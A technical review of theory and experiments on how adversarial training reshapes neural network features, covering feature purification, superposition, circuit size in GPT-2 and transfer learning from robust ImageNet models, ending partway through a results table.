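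A linear model has no hidden features, so adversarial training can only change how much weight each input gets, and a penalty can do that too. *Homogenization of $\ell_2$-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (Sabelli, 2026) makes this precise for linear regression with Gaussian inputs and a Euclidean attacker. Up to constant factors, the loss evolves as it would in ordinary least squares with weight decay whose strength changes during training. For example, with an attack budget of 0.5 and a weight vector of length 1, the equivalent penalty strength is 0.46 when the typical error is 1 and 0.06 when it is 0.1. If training converges, the final weights are those of ridge regression, which is least squares with a fixed amount of weight decay.

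Kernel models have hidden features, but training does not change them. The best-known example is the neural tangent kernel, which approximates a very wide network by assuming that its hidden units stay close to their random starting values. Adversarial training changes only how such a model combines its features, so the theory rules out by assumption any change in the features themselves.

Simple models may not reproduce the vulnerability that adversarial training is meant to fix. Li and Li (2024) note in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* that earlier work proved standard and adversarial training lead a linear classifier to the same decision boundary when the classes are Gaussian clusters and the attacker is limited in the Euclidean norm. Standard training would then already make the classifier robust, but it does not make real networks robust.

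### A dense mixture in every neuron

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, analysed a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units whose weights change a great deal during training. Their data follow a sparse-coding model, in which each input is a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary:

$$x = Mz+\xi,\qquad y=\mathrm{sign}\Big(\sum_j w^\star_j z_j\Big)$$

The columns of M are d orthogonal patterns. The vector z holds the strength of each pattern in the input, and only about k of its d entries are nonzero. The term ξ is noise. The weights w* are similar in size, so every pattern has a similar influence on the label.

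Each neuron starts with random weights, which happen to lie slightly closer to some patterns than to others. Allen-Zhu and Li proved that a neuron with a clear early lead for one pattern keeps growing towards that pattern. After training on clean data, its weights are roughly, up to scale and constants,

$$w \approx M_j+\frac{k}{d}\sum_{j'\neq j} w^\star_{j'}M_{j'}$$

The first term is the pure feature. The second is what they call a dense mixture, a tiny amount of every other pattern.

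Suppose there are a million patterns, and each image contains 400 of them with strengths of 0.05 or −0.05, which gives the image a length of 1. Every pattern counts equally towards the label and has its own neuron, which ignores responses smaller than 0.025. On a clean image, a pattern that is present contributes 0.05 to its neuron's response. The mixture typically contributes only 0.0004, because the 400 patterns have different signs and mostly cancel.

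An attacker can instead add a small amount of each of the million patterns, all with the same sign. A perturbation of length 0.01 then changes each neuron's response by 0.004, ten times the mixture's usual contribution. All 400 active neurons shift in the same direction, so the network's score changes by 1.6. This flips nearly every prediction, because the score's typical size is about 0.7. If the neurons contained no mixtures, the same perturbation would change the score by 0.004. Even the most harmful perturbation of that length would change it by only 0.2, compared with a typical score size of 0.5.

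The mixtures come from gradient descent. Each step moves a neuron in a direction that correlates with the label across the training set. The weighted sum of all the patterns correlates with the label, so a little of it accumulates in every neuron. This happens even if the direction is useless as a classifier in noisy data, because each step depends only on the local correlation. Allen-Zhu and Li note that even a network that starts with pure features acquires mixtures if clean training continues.

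Clean images barely activate the mixtures, so clean training does little to remove them. Adversarial examples do activate them and raise the loss, and gradient descent can then lower the loss by removing the mixtures. Allen-Zhu and Li call this feature purification.

### The theorems

Allen-Zhu and Li proved that clean training produces a network with nearly perfect accuracy on clean test data and almost no robust accuracy. A perturbation slightly shorter than 1/√k changes nearly every prediction. Its direction depends on the label and the patterns but not on the network, so the same perturbation also fools networks trained independently. The result holds with unlimited training data, with a very large number of training steps, and with a regularizer that adds a cubic term to ordinary weight decay. The fragility is therefore not a matter of overfitting. (The minimum-norm results of Vardi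 and colleagues point the same way for other data.)

They then proved that adversarial training with the fast gradient method, a one-step attack like FGSM, repairs this network. The resulting network is nearly perfectly accurate against every Euclidean perturbation up to slightly less than 1/√k, including some that defeat the clean-trained network. The squared change in the weights is a vanishing fraction of their squared length. Similar results hold in the maximum norm, where clean training fails at a perturbation size of about 1/k² and adversarial training succeeds up to about 1/k^1.75.

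A further theorem shows that neither a polynomial of fixed degree nor the neural tangent kernel of the same network, both of which have fixed features, does better than guessing against certain very small maximum-norm perturbations. This holds even if the data contain no noise and a linear classifier can separate the classes perfectly. In the example with a million patterns, a linear classifier that adds up all the strengths has a typical score of 1, but a perturbation of length 0.01 can change it by 10. The score changes this much because the classifier adds up a million tiny changes to patterns that are absent from the image, each of which a ReLU unit with a threshold would ignore.

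This lower bound holds for any training algorithm, so it distinguishes between kinds of model rather than training methods. It explains why a robust network needs features suited to the data, but it is not evidence that a penalty would fail to produce those features in a network that can learn them.

The proofs also assume a simplified setup in which adversarial training starts from a clean-trained network, the output weights stay fixed, and a schedule raises the neurons' thresholds during clean training. Allen-Zhu and Li expect adversarial training from a random start to prevent the mixtures from forming, but their theorem does not cover that case.

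### Measurements in AlexNet and ResNet-34

Allen-Zhu and Li looked for purification in ResNet-34 and AlexNet networks trained on CIFAR-10. They measured the absolute cosine similarity between each neuron's weights at random initialization, after clean training, and after adversarial training. If the theory is right, a neuron's weights after clean and adversarial training should be similar to each other (above 0.8, say), but both should differ from its initial weights (below 0.2, say). They report that most neurons fit this pattern. In ResNet-34, adversarial training raised robust accuracy from 0% to over 42%.

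A cosine of 0.8 is weaker evidence for a small change than it sounds, because 36% of the weights' squared length still lies in other directions. Allen-Zhu and Li also stopped adversarial training once the network regained its earlier robustness, because neurons could otherwise change much more or even swap places. The comparison therefore shows that a modest change can be enough, but not that adversarial training usually makes only modest changes.

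To study deeper layers of ResNet-34 one at a time, they used this procedure:

1. They trained the whole network adversarially for 50 epochs.
2. They froze all the layers before a chosen one, reset the remaining layers to random weights, and trained those layers on clean images.
3. They trained the same layers adversarially.

After the second step, robust accuracy was 0%, even though the frozen layers came from a robust network. The third step restored robust accuracy, usually in fewer than 50 epochs. The chosen layers ranged from the 9th to the 29th of 31 convolutional layers. Robust early features therefore do not protect a network whose later layers receive ordinary training. This is consistent with dense mixtures forming in every layer, but the later layers could also have learned to amplify small differences for some other reason.

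In another test, closer to the idea of a dense mixture, Allen-Zhu and Li rebuilt images as sums of a network's learned features, using as few features as possible. This took fewer robust features than ordinary ones, and in AlexNet's first layer about 4% of the robust features were enough. When they rebuilt adversarial perturbations from the robust features, perturbations against a clean-trained network took many more features than those against a robust network. Perturbations against the robust network also looked more like real images.

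This may explain image-like gradients. In the example, the score's gradient at an image is mostly a sum of all million patterns, which would look like noise. Once the mixtures are gone, the gradient consists of the 400 patterns that the image contains.

### Strong, rare features and weak, common ones

Li and Li gave a different account, which models images as collections of patches. Each class has one robust and one non-robust feature, and every patch contains one of the two plus noise. The robust feature is strong but appears in few patches, like the ears of a cat. The non-robust feature is weak but appears in many, like a faint texture. Either feature is enough to classify clean images, so both robust and non-robust networks can fit the training data, and the training process determines which kind of network results.

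Their simulation has 16 patches. The robust feature appears in one patch with a strength of 2, and the non-robust feature appears in the other 15 with a strength of 1. The activation function is cubic near zero, so early in training the network learns a feature faster when the sum of its cubed strengths is larger. This sum is 8 for the robust feature and 15 for the non-robust one. The non-robust feature gets ahead, and its lead widens because a feature grows faster the more the network has already learned of it. Once the network classifies the training images well, the loss is nearly flat and learning almost stops while the robust feature is still close to its starting level.

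Adversarial training begins in much the same way, because the network hardly responds to anything and a one-step attack has little effect. Once the network relies on the non-robust feature, the attacker, who can change each value by up to 1.2, can erase that feature completely, while 0.8 of the robust feature remains. The non-robust feature stops growing and the robust one overtakes it. In the simulation, this happened after about 150 of 1,000 steps, and robust accuracy stayed at zero until then.

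Li and Li proved results for both standard and adversarial training of a convolutional network with one hidden layer and random initial weights. After standard training, the network has nearly perfect clean accuracy but almost no robust accuracy, and it still classifies images correctly without their robust features. After adversarial training, it has nearly perfect robust accuracy and classifies images correctly without their non-robust features. As in the purification theory, the harmful perturbation depends on the data but not on the network, so both theories leave out the bugs that Crawford and colleagues found.

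Li and Li also tracked robust and non-robust features in networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Like Ilyas and colleagues, they rebuilt images to match the hidden responses of either a standard network or a robust one. During standard training, accuracy rose mainly on the images rebuilt from the standard network. Adversarial training limited that rise and improved accuracy on the images rebuilt from the robust network. The result fits the theory, but the test is partly circular because it defines robust features as whatever an adversarially trained network responds to.

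### Whether features are cleaned, dropped or gained

According to Allen-Zhu and Li, adversarial training cleans a small part of each existing feature, without adding robust features or removing non-robust ones. In Li and Li's account, it suppresses non-robust features and strengthens robust ones that standard training leaves almost unlearned.

Part of the disagreement is about what to count as a feature. Allen-Zhu and Li count each neuron as a feature, and each neuron keeps its main pattern. But by Ilyas and colleagues' definition, the sum of all the patterns is a non-robust feature. Removing the mixtures removes this feature from the network, even though no neuron disappears.

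The theories differ more on whether an ordinary network already contains the robust features. In the sparse-coding model, such a network has to learn the individual patterns to classify inputs despite the noise. In the patch model, it can classify clean images without the robust features, so it hardly learns them. Photographs might well contain both kinds of structure.

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) provides some support for the theory that adversarial training makes networks drop features. Elimadi trained small networks to compress 100 inputs into 20 numbers and then reconstruct them. Thirty inputs were strong, with values up to 6, and 70 were weak, with values up to 0.2. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 weak inputs at all four levels of sparsity tested, while the standard network kept all 100 inputs at two of those levels.

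The design made this outcome likely. The attack could change an input by up to a tenth of the average input length, or roughly 1, which is about five times the largest value a weak input could take. The loss was the squared reconstruction error, so omitting a weak input from the reconstruction added only about 1/900 as much to the loss as omitting a strong one. The task also had no classes. Elimadi describes the explanation as conceptual, not a formal derivation.

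Which robust features a network gains may also depend on its size. In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2026) trained 60 networks of each of several architectures using six robust training methods. Even at each network's most robust epoch, 5,217 training images were misclassified by all 60 ResNet-18 networks, compared with 1,559 for the much larger WRN-34-10.

Lee and Chung extended the patch model to include a robust feature that a small network cannot represent. They proved that if a larger robust network supplies confident labels for images with this feature, the small network memorizes noise in those images, and the memorized noise eventually overpowers the robust feature it has learned. The small network memorizes much less if the larger network is uncertain. In this theory, robust training can make features worse as well as better.

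### When ordinary features are enough

Mousavi-Hosseini, Javanmard and Erdogdu (2025), in *Robust Feature Learning for Multi-Index Models in High Dimensions*, proved that a robust network sometimes needs no special features. In a multi-index model, the target depends on the input only through its values along a few directions:

$$\mathbb{E}[y\mid x]=g(u_1^\top x,\dots,u_k^\top x)$$

Here k is much smaller than the number of input dimensions. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues assumed that the attacker's perturbations are bounded in Euclidean norm, that the loss is the squared error, and that the target and the input's values along the relevant directions are independent of its values along the others. Under these conditions, projecting the input onto these k directions is optimal for robust prediction too, because averaging a predictor over the irrelevant directions never increases its worst-case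 loss.

One can therefore train the hidden layer normally to find the directions, freeze it, and train only the output weights (the readout) adversarially. The number of extra examples needed for robustness does not depend on the number of inputs. Some directions may be robust and others not, and adversarial training of the readout picks out the useful ones.

In experiments with 100 inputs and one relevant direction, this procedure gave a lower error under attack than adversarially training all layers from a random start. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues also tried starting from an ordinarily trained network on MNIST, which raised accuracy under attack from 82% to 87.2% at a perturbation budget of 0.3. But they then retrained every layer adversarially, so this result does not show that ordinary features are enough. The gain may come from short training, since the network without the ordinary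 start was trained for only 11 epochs. In Allen-Zhu and Li's longer runs on CIFAR-10, ResNet-34's accuracy under attack at 8/255 was 46.0% from a clean-trained start and 45.7% from a random one.

The assumption of independence is essential. Suppose two inputs have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, and the target equals the first input. An ordinary linear model gives them weights of 1 and 0. At an attack budget equivalent to a ridge penalty of 0.5, the best robust weights are about 0.48 and 0.31. The robust model uses an input that the target ignores because dividing the weight between two correlated inputs makes the model harder to attack.

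The attacker's norm also matters. Against a weak maximum-norm attacker, the best robust linear model reduces the magnitude of every weight by about the same amount, which generally changes the direction of the weight vector. The theorem's conditions do not describe the usual image experiments, because neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated and most of these experiments use the maximum norm.

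The same assumption explains the conflict with feature purification. Without noise, the label in the sparse-coding model also depends on a single direction, the weighted sum of all the patterns. If the multi-index theorem applied, a robust classifier would need only that direction, but that direction is fragile, and adversarial training removes it from the neurons. The theorem does not apply because the patterns are sparse. The input's values along other directions carry information about which patterns are present, and a robust network uses this information to ignore the absent ones.

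The retraining test on ResNet-34 does not contradict Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues either. It combined robust early layers with ordinary later ones, whereas their procedure combines an ordinary early layer with a robust readout.

### Whether an input-gradient penalty would have the same effect

For linear regression, Sabelli's result almost fully answers whether an explicit penalty reproduces the effects of adversarial training, because weight decay penalizes the gradient of a linear model's prediction. The theorems of Allen-Zhu and Li and of Li and Li concern training on perturbed inputs and do not extend to a penalty at clean inputs. However, both use one-step attacks, which, like the penalty, rely on a single input gradient per example.

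In the sparse-coding example, a penalty would probably remove the mixtures, because doing so would greatly reduce the penalty while barely affecting clean accuracy. The gradient of the score at a clean image has a length of about 160 with the mixtures and 20 without them. Johnson and Rim note that a local linear expansion, unlike PGD, cannot account for units that switch on or off. But no unit switches in this example, because the harmful perturbation shifts each neuron by 0.004 and every neuron is about 0.025 from its threshold.

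Allen-Zhu and Li also smooth their ReLUs by adding noise before the activation, which should avoid the optimization problem that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found with ordinary ReLUs. A proof would still have to track how the weights change throughout penalized training and show that the network doesn't lower the loss gradient by increasing its margins while keeping the mixtures.

In the patch model, as in the example with 10,000 weak inputs, which feature a gradient penalty favours depends on the norm. This can be seen by comparing two networks from Li and Li's simulation, each with a margin of 1 and with activations treated as linear. The gradient of the network that uses only the robust feature has absolute entries that sum to 0.5 and a Euclidean length of 0.5. For the network that uses only the non-robust feature, the sum is 1 and the length is 0.26. Only a penalty on the sum therefore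 favours the robust feature.

Penalizing the right norm does not guarantee that the network learns the right features. An attack of size 1.2 erases the non-robust feature entirely, whereas a penalty only adds to the loss when the network uses that feature, so a weak penalty could leave it in place. The penalty would also have to act before the classification loss became too small for the robust feature to grow. A strong enough penalty plausibly would, because it prevents the network from reaching a low loss through the non-robust feature alone.

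In the multi-index setting, ordinary training already finds the right hidden features, so a penalty would only have to tune the readout. This seems easier, but Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues prove their guarantees for a readout trained adversarially, not for one tuned with a penalty.

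## What measurements inside networks show

Theories differ on whether adversarial training cleans a network's features, drops some of them or adds new ones. Researchers have tried to settle this by measuring hidden layers, nearly always comparing adversarially trained networks with standard ones. These comparisons can show that adversarial training changes features, but testing whether an explicit penalty would make the same changes requires a third network trained with that penalty.

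### Features that overlap

A layer of 20 units can represent more than 20 features if few of them are active at once. Each feature has its own direction in the layer's activity, but more than 20 directions can't all be at right angles, so activating one feature also slightly activates others. Researchers call this arrangement superposition and its side effect interference. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) argues that interference is a major cause of adversarial examples, and possibly the main one.

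They used the same kind of small model as Elimadi, with 100 input features and 20 hidden units:

$$h=Wx,\qquad \hat x=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h+b)$$

Each column of W is the direction of one feature. If all 100 columns have length 1 and spread evenly over the 20 dimensions, the gradient of each reconstructed feature before the ReLU has length √(100/20), or about 2.2, compared with 1 if the features did not overlap. An attacker whose perturbation is limited in Euclidean norm can therefore change a reconstructed feature 2.2 times as much as without overlap, by adding or subtracting a little of every feature that overlaps with it. The mixtures in the feature purification theory fail in much the same way.

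Gorton and Lewis measured superposition as the sum of the squared weights divided by the number of hidden units. This is roughly the number of features per dimension, because the weight column of a represented feature has a length of about 1. They trained 30 models on data of varying sparsity and found that those with more superposition were generally more vulnerable to attack. They then trained new models on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs. These had fewer features per dimension than the original models at the same sparsity, and in one pair they compared closely, the robust model had about half as much interference.

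However, weight decay penalizes the sum of squared weights, so a parameter penalty would lower this measure too. Gorton and Lewis did not train a model with such a penalty. A lower value could also mean that the columns are shorter rather than fewer.

In real networks nobody knows the true features, so researchers estimate them with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activity as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on ResNet-18 networks with different degrees of robustness on ImageNet. With the same number of active directions, the autoencoders reconstructed the more robust networks' activity more accurately. They take this as a sign of less superposition and could think of no other explanation. But the robust networks' activity may vary in fewer directions, which would make it easier to reconstruct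 whether or not the features overlap.

In the last stage of the network, PGD examples activated 351 dictionary features on average, compared with 126 for clean images and 128 for FGSM examples. This fits the idea that strong attacks work through many features at once.

### Fewer features or more

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, counted features in another way and found that adversarial training can increase their number. They trained a sparse autoencoder on each layer, calculated the share pᵢ of the total activity that each dictionary feature accounted for, and converted the shares into an effective number of features:

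$$F=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i\Big)$$

Four equally active features give F = 4. If one feature accounts for 70% of the activity and the other three for 10% each, F is about 2.6. A layer is in superposition if F exceeds its number of units. On small models with known features, this estimate correlated at 0.94 with the reference value.

Bereska and colleagues then trained networks on PGD examples of increasing strength. The tasks included Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images that is harder to classify than MNIST.

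| Network and task | Effective features after adversarial training |
|---|---|
| MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, two classes | Up to twice as many |
| MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, ten classes | Up to 60% fewer |
| One hidden layer with 8 units or filters, MNIST | Fewer, whatever the number of classes |
| One hidden layer with 512 units or 64 filters, MNIST | More, even with ten classes |
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, early layers | Up to 50% fewer |
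| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, late layers | Up to four times as many |

They suggest that a network with spare capacity adds features that help it resist attacks, while a small network or one with a hard task has to give up features. This would fit the results of Gorton and Lewis, since a ResNet-18 that must distinguish 1,000 classes probably has little spare capacity. It would also mean that the theories of dropped and added features could each be right for different networks, or even for different layers of one network.

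The explanation is still tentative. In some networks, moderate attacks raised the count and stronger ones lowered it, which Bereska and colleagues could not explain. The counts also depend on the autoencoder's settings, so they are useful only for comparing networks measured the same way.

Bereska and colleagues tested dropout, which randomly switches units off during training. On a simple artificial task, dropout alone reduced the number of effective features by up to half, so a fall in the number of features is not unique to adversarial training. They did not train networks with a penalty on weights or gradients.

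On Elimadi's synthetic data set, adversarial training dropped exactly the weak inputs, which Elimadi had labelled non-robust in advance. In another run, all 100 inputs had the same strength, and adversarial training still dropped more of them than standard training did. These inputs were all equally robust, so the loss of non-robust features can't be the whole explanation.

Overlap between features also seems to matter. The features that the adversarially trained model kept tended to point in opposite directions, which limits the harm from sharing a dimension because activating one pushes the other below zero, and the ReLU sets it to zero. But Elimadi reported results only for sparsity levels where adversarial training consistently dropped more features. Both models dropped most features when the data was much denser and kept them all when it was much sparser.

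Elimadi did not train a penalized model either. Weight decay would probably also drop the weak inputs first, because representing a weak input takes about as much weight as representing a strong one but reduces the reconstruction error far less. The loss of weak features in this model may therefore not be specific to adversarial training.

### Simpler features but not always smaller circuits

If a robust network has simpler features, the computation that uses them might be simpler too. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) tested this with GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters. Elimadi continued training one copy of the trained model normally and others adversarially, on the same billion tokens of text in the same order. The attack used ten PGD steps to alter the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent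 words or parts of words. In the main comparison, adversarial training reduced the rise in loss under attack from 1.64 to 0.36.

The test task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. The two models had accuracies of 99.6% and 99.4%, so a difference in ability cannot explain a difference in their features.

A sparse autoencoder reconstructed the robust model's activity with 2.7% less error. The robust model also used 26% fewer dictionary features at the relevant words (1,196 compared with 1,612). These results are consistent with a measurement that doesn't use an autoencoder, which showed that activity became more concentrated in its main directions as adversarial training got stronger.

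Elimadi then looked for the circuit behind the task. This circuit is the set of internal connections that can reproduce the model's behaviour when all other connections carry values from a sentence with the names swapped. A circuit's faithfulness is the share of the original behaviour it recovers.

| Faithfulness | Connections needed, standard model | Connections needed, robust model |
|---|---|---|
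| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

The robust model's circuit was smaller only at high faithfulness. Three other adversarially trained models that passed Elimadi's checks also needed fewer connections than the standard model at 90% and 95%, and so did the robust model in a pair trained on different text. But the fourfold gap at the 90% level reflects only a few percentage points of faithfulness, because the standard model had already reached 87% with 1,000 connections. The robust model reached 97% with 2,000 connections but fell back to 92% with 4,000, so it did not stay above the 95% level as connections were added.

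This is the best controlled of the feature studies, because the models share a starting point, training data and performance on the task. But it did not include a model trained with a penalty. Training a third copy with a penalty on the loss gradient at the embeddings would have directly tested whether a penalty simplifies features in the same way.

### How far an attack moves the hidden layer

Other studies measure how much an attack changes a hidden layer's response. *Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective* (2023) found that clean and attacked images produce similar responses in adversarially trained networks but quite different ones in standard networks. This similarity is evidence of smoothness inside the network, which a penalty on sensitivity might also produce, but it does not show what the layers respond to.

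Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026), in *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, compared such measurements with accuracy in 48 small networks trained on 1,000 MNIST digits. Three networks had standard training and 45 had adversarial training. None was trained with a penalty. The adversarial training used three one-step attacks at five budgets. One attack was FGSM, and the other two scaled the input gradient to a fixed Euclidean or maximum norm. At each network's last hidden layer, they measured how far an attack moved each image's representation, relative to the typical distance between clean images.

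The networks trained with the maximum-norm scaling lost the least accuracy when tested on the attacks used to train them. But at the larger budgets, their representations moved the most on average across all three attacks. Ismalej and colleagues conclude that the same defences can rank in opposite orders on accuracy and geometry.

Most of the disagreement probably comes from unequal attacks. FGSM changes every pixel by the full budget, while the maximum-norm scaling does so only for the pixel with the steepest gradient. At the same nominal budget, a standard network lost 23 points of accuracy to FGSM and only 5.5 to the scaled attack. Under FGSM at the largest budget, accuracy and geometry ranked the networks in the same order:

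| Training | Accuracy lost under FGSM | Relative movement of the representation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 85.6 points | 0.414 |
| Maximum-norm scaling | 72.1 points | 0.300 |
| FGSM | 32.6 points | 0.206 |

Movement and accuracy are still not interchangeable measures. The network trained with the maximum-norm scaling achieved about half of the FGSM-trained network's reduction in movement, but only a quarter of its improvement in accuracy. A penalty could likewise reduce movement in the hidden layers without improving accuracy nearly as much.

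### Whether robust networks resemble one another

If robustness changes features regardless of how a network acquires it, different robust networks should end up with similar features. Jones, Springer and colleagues (2022), in *If you've trained one you've trained them all*, found this similarity across architectures. The usual similarity score, linear CKA, runs from 0 to 1 and measures whether two layers' responses to the same images vary together. It can be misleading because different features often appear in the same images. For example, a network that detects cats' ears and one that detects cats' tails respond to much the same photographs.

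To separate such features, Jones and colleagues rebuilt images much as Ilyas and colleagues had, for example by altering a picture of a toucan until one network responded to it as it did to a cat. If that network uses only tails, the result should be a toucan with a cat's tail, and a network that uses ears won't respond to it as a cat. *A Better Metric of Neural Network Similarity* (Jones, 2022) reports that average similarity across nine architectures trained on ImageNet was 0.67 on ordinary photographs and much lower on rebuilt images. Similarity rose as the networks became more robust. *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks* (Nanda, Speicher and colleagues, 2022) similarly found that networks are usually less alike in their later layers, but that adversarial training reduces this decline.

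Part of the rise on rebuilt images may be due to how they look. An image rebuilt from a standard network still looks like the toucan, so other networks are unlikely to respond to it as a cat. But one rebuilt from a robust network contains visible parts of the cat, which almost any network can recognize.

Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, repeated the test with four similarity measures and three data sets. On ImageNet, similarity rose with robustness on both ordinary and rebuilt images. On CIFAR-10 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet, it rose consistently only on rebuilt images, while on ordinary images just one of the four measures showed a significant increase.

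The robust networks' predictions on ordinary images agreed less often as robustness increased, and much less often than was possible given their accuracies. When Klabunde and colleagues replaced the last layer of each robust network with a newly trained one, the resulting networks agreed more often than the original robust networks did, and more often than standard networks. The disagreement therefore seems to arise mainly in the final layer, while the features below it are more alike.

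Another test is to join two networks. Balogh and Jelasity (2023), in *On the Functional Similarity of Robust and Non-Robust Neural Representations*, connected the early layers of one CIFAR-10 network to the later layers of another through a simple trained layer. Joining robust and standard networks preserved clean accuracy wherever they made the connection. Robust accuracy mostly disappeared, even when they trained the connecting layer adversarially; the main exception was a robust network whose last layers came from a standard one. Joining two robust networks preserved both kinds of accuracy.

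The exception is surprising because Allen-Zhu and Li found that retraining the later layers of a robust network on clean images removed all its robustness. Balogh and Jelasity suggest that the classes are already well separated near the output, which makes the last layers easy to exchange. Borrowed layers may also do less harm than retrained ones because they were not trained to exploit small differences in the robust network's features.

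All four research groups compared adversarially trained networks with one another or with standard ones. None included a penalty-trained network, so their results don't show whether a penalty leads to the same features. Researchers who test this should not expect a perfect match, because Klabunde and colleagues found that even two adversarially trained networks can differ considerably.

### Penalizing the hidden layer itself

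In *On 1/n neural representation and robustness*, Nassar, Sokol and colleagues (2020) used a penalty to change the hidden layer and then measured robustness. Recordings from about 10,000 neurons in the visual cortex of mice had shown that the variance of their activity along the nth main direction falls roughly as 1/n. Nassar and colleagues penalized departures from this pattern beyond the tenth direction, so the target variance for the 20th direction, for example, was half that of the tenth.

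On MNIST, a penalized network with one hidden layer of 2,000 units was clearly more robust to FGSM and 40-step PGD than an unpenalized one, even though it was not trained on adversarial images. Its hidden features also seemed to respond to more relevant parts of the digits. Nassar and colleagues acknowledged that it was far less robust than networks with the best defences, and they did not compare it with an adversarially trained network.

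The penalty spread the hidden activity over many more directions than ordinary training did. In Elimadi's language models, adversarial training instead concentrated the activity in fewer directions. The two experiments differ in almost every other respect, including how much robustness they achieved, but they raise the possibility that a penalty can make a network more robust while changing its hidden layers differently from adversarial training.

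## Whether the gain in transfer learning needs adversarial training

Transfer learning tests how useful a network's hidden features are. Researchers pretrain a network on one task, usually ImageNet classification, and reuse it on another. In the simpler test, they freeze the network and train only a new readout, a linear layer that turns the last hidden layer's activity into scores for the new classes. Accuracy then depends on how well the existing features separate those classes. In the other test, fine-tuning, they train all the weights on the new task, starting from the pretrained values. Fine-tuning can change features that don't suit the task, so the frozen test better measures the features learned in pretraining.

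### Frozen features and fine-tuning

Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, used both tests. They pretrained a ResNet-18, a ResNet-50 and two wider versions of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, using either standard training or PGD adversarial training at nine Euclidean budgets from 0.01 to 5. They then transferred the networks to 12 other image datasets and compared the best standard network with the best robust one.

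With frozen features, the robust networks raised accuracy from 81.3% to 95.5% on CIFAR-10, from 60.1% to 81.2% on CIFAR-100 and from 38.5% to 44.2% on photographs of aircraft. For textures, flowers and pets, the gain was less than 0.3 points. With fine-tuning, the gain was 3 points on CIFAR-100, 1 point on CIFAR-10 and at most 1.4 points on the other datasets.

The robust networks transferred better despite being less accurate on ImageNet. A ResNet-50 trained with a budget of 3 reached 62.8% on ImageNet, compared with 75.8% for the standard network, but its frozen features gave 94.8% on CIFAR-10, compared with 79.6% for the standard network's. ImageNet accuracy still helps. Among six other architectures trained with a budget of 3, those with higher ImageNet accuracy were also more accurate on CIFAR-10 after fine-tuning.

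The size of the gain depends heavily on the budget. At a budget of 3, the frozen adversarially trained ResNet-50 beat the standard one on only three of the 12 collections (the two CIFAR sets and aircraft). On seven of the others, its best budget was 0.1 or less, and the gain at that budget was under one point for all but textures.

The widest network also makes the overall comparison hard to interpret, because it had the best robust result with frozen features on all 12 collections. Training it with a budget of 0.01 raised its CIFAR-10 accuracy from 79.8% to 89.9%, while the same budget changed that of the other three networks by less than three points. A perturbation of this size, spread evenly over an ImageNet photograph, changes each colour value by less than a hundredth of one step on the 255-step scale. Resisting such a small change seems unlikely to improve the features so much, and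 an unrelated difference between the two training runs may be responsible.

### When the new task has few images

Utrera, Kravitz and colleagues (2020) found in *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better* that the gain is largest when the new task has little data. They retrained the last nine convolutional layers and the readout of ResNet-50s pretrained on ImageNet. The robust network in the table had a Euclidean budget of 3 and an ImageNet accuracy of 57.9%, compared with 76.1% for the standard one. KMNIST is a set of handwritten Japanese characters.

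| New task | Standard, 400 images | Robust, 400 images | Standard, all images | Robust, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 66.8% | 71.7% | 95.4% | 95.9% |
| SVHN | 37.3% | 62.0% | 95.3% | 96.0% |
| KMNIST | 52.5% | 71.7% | 98.1% | 98.4% |

When trained on all the images, a network that started from scratch on SVHN or KMNIST was more accurate than either pretrained network. The robust features are therefore a better starting point, but their advantage almost disappears once there is enough data for a network to learn features from the new task.

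### Three explanations and what they predict

Utrera and colleagues think that robust networks transfer better because their features capture more of what people see in an image. For each CIFAR-10 test image, they estimated which training image had most influenced the network's prediction. That image belonged to the same class as the test image 78.6% of the time in the robust network and 55.1% in the standard one, although the networks' accuracies differed by only about four points. If this explanation is right, a network pretrained with an input-gradient penalty should transfer equally well only if the penalty makes it learn the same features as adversarial training. The two robust Swin-B networks have similar gradients, which gives some reason to expect that it would.

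Another possibility is that smoothness acts as ordinary regularization and stops the network from fitting details that matter only for the original task. If so, a network trained with an explicit penalty should transfer about as well as an equally smooth, adversarially trained one, and other regularizers should help too.

The gain might also depend on image resolution. CIFAR images are 32 pixels across, so researchers enlarge them for ImageNet networks, which makes them blurry. A standard network may rely on fine detail that these images lack. Natural images vary little in their finest detail, so an input-gradient penalty should discourage a network from using it. The penalized network should then do better than a standard one on blurry images but not on sharp ones. A network pretrained on blurred photographs should show the same gain, even if it is vulnerable to adversarial attacks.

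### Sharp and blurry images

Salman and colleagues tested the effect of resolution by shrinking every image in the 12 collections to 32 pixels across and enlarging it again. The table shows the accuracy of frozen ResNet-50 features:

| New task | Standard, original images | Robust (ε = 3), original images | Standard, shrunken images | Robust (ε = 3), shrunken images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 79.6% | 94.8% | 79.6% | 94.8% |
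| Caltech-101 (objects) | 89.0% | 87.4% | 56.6% | 78.9% |
| Flowers | 91.3% | 86.5% | 66.7% | 78.3% |
| Pets | 90.9% | 82.5% | 54.0% | 69.4% |
| Food | 65.5% | 58.9% | 36.5% | 46.5% |

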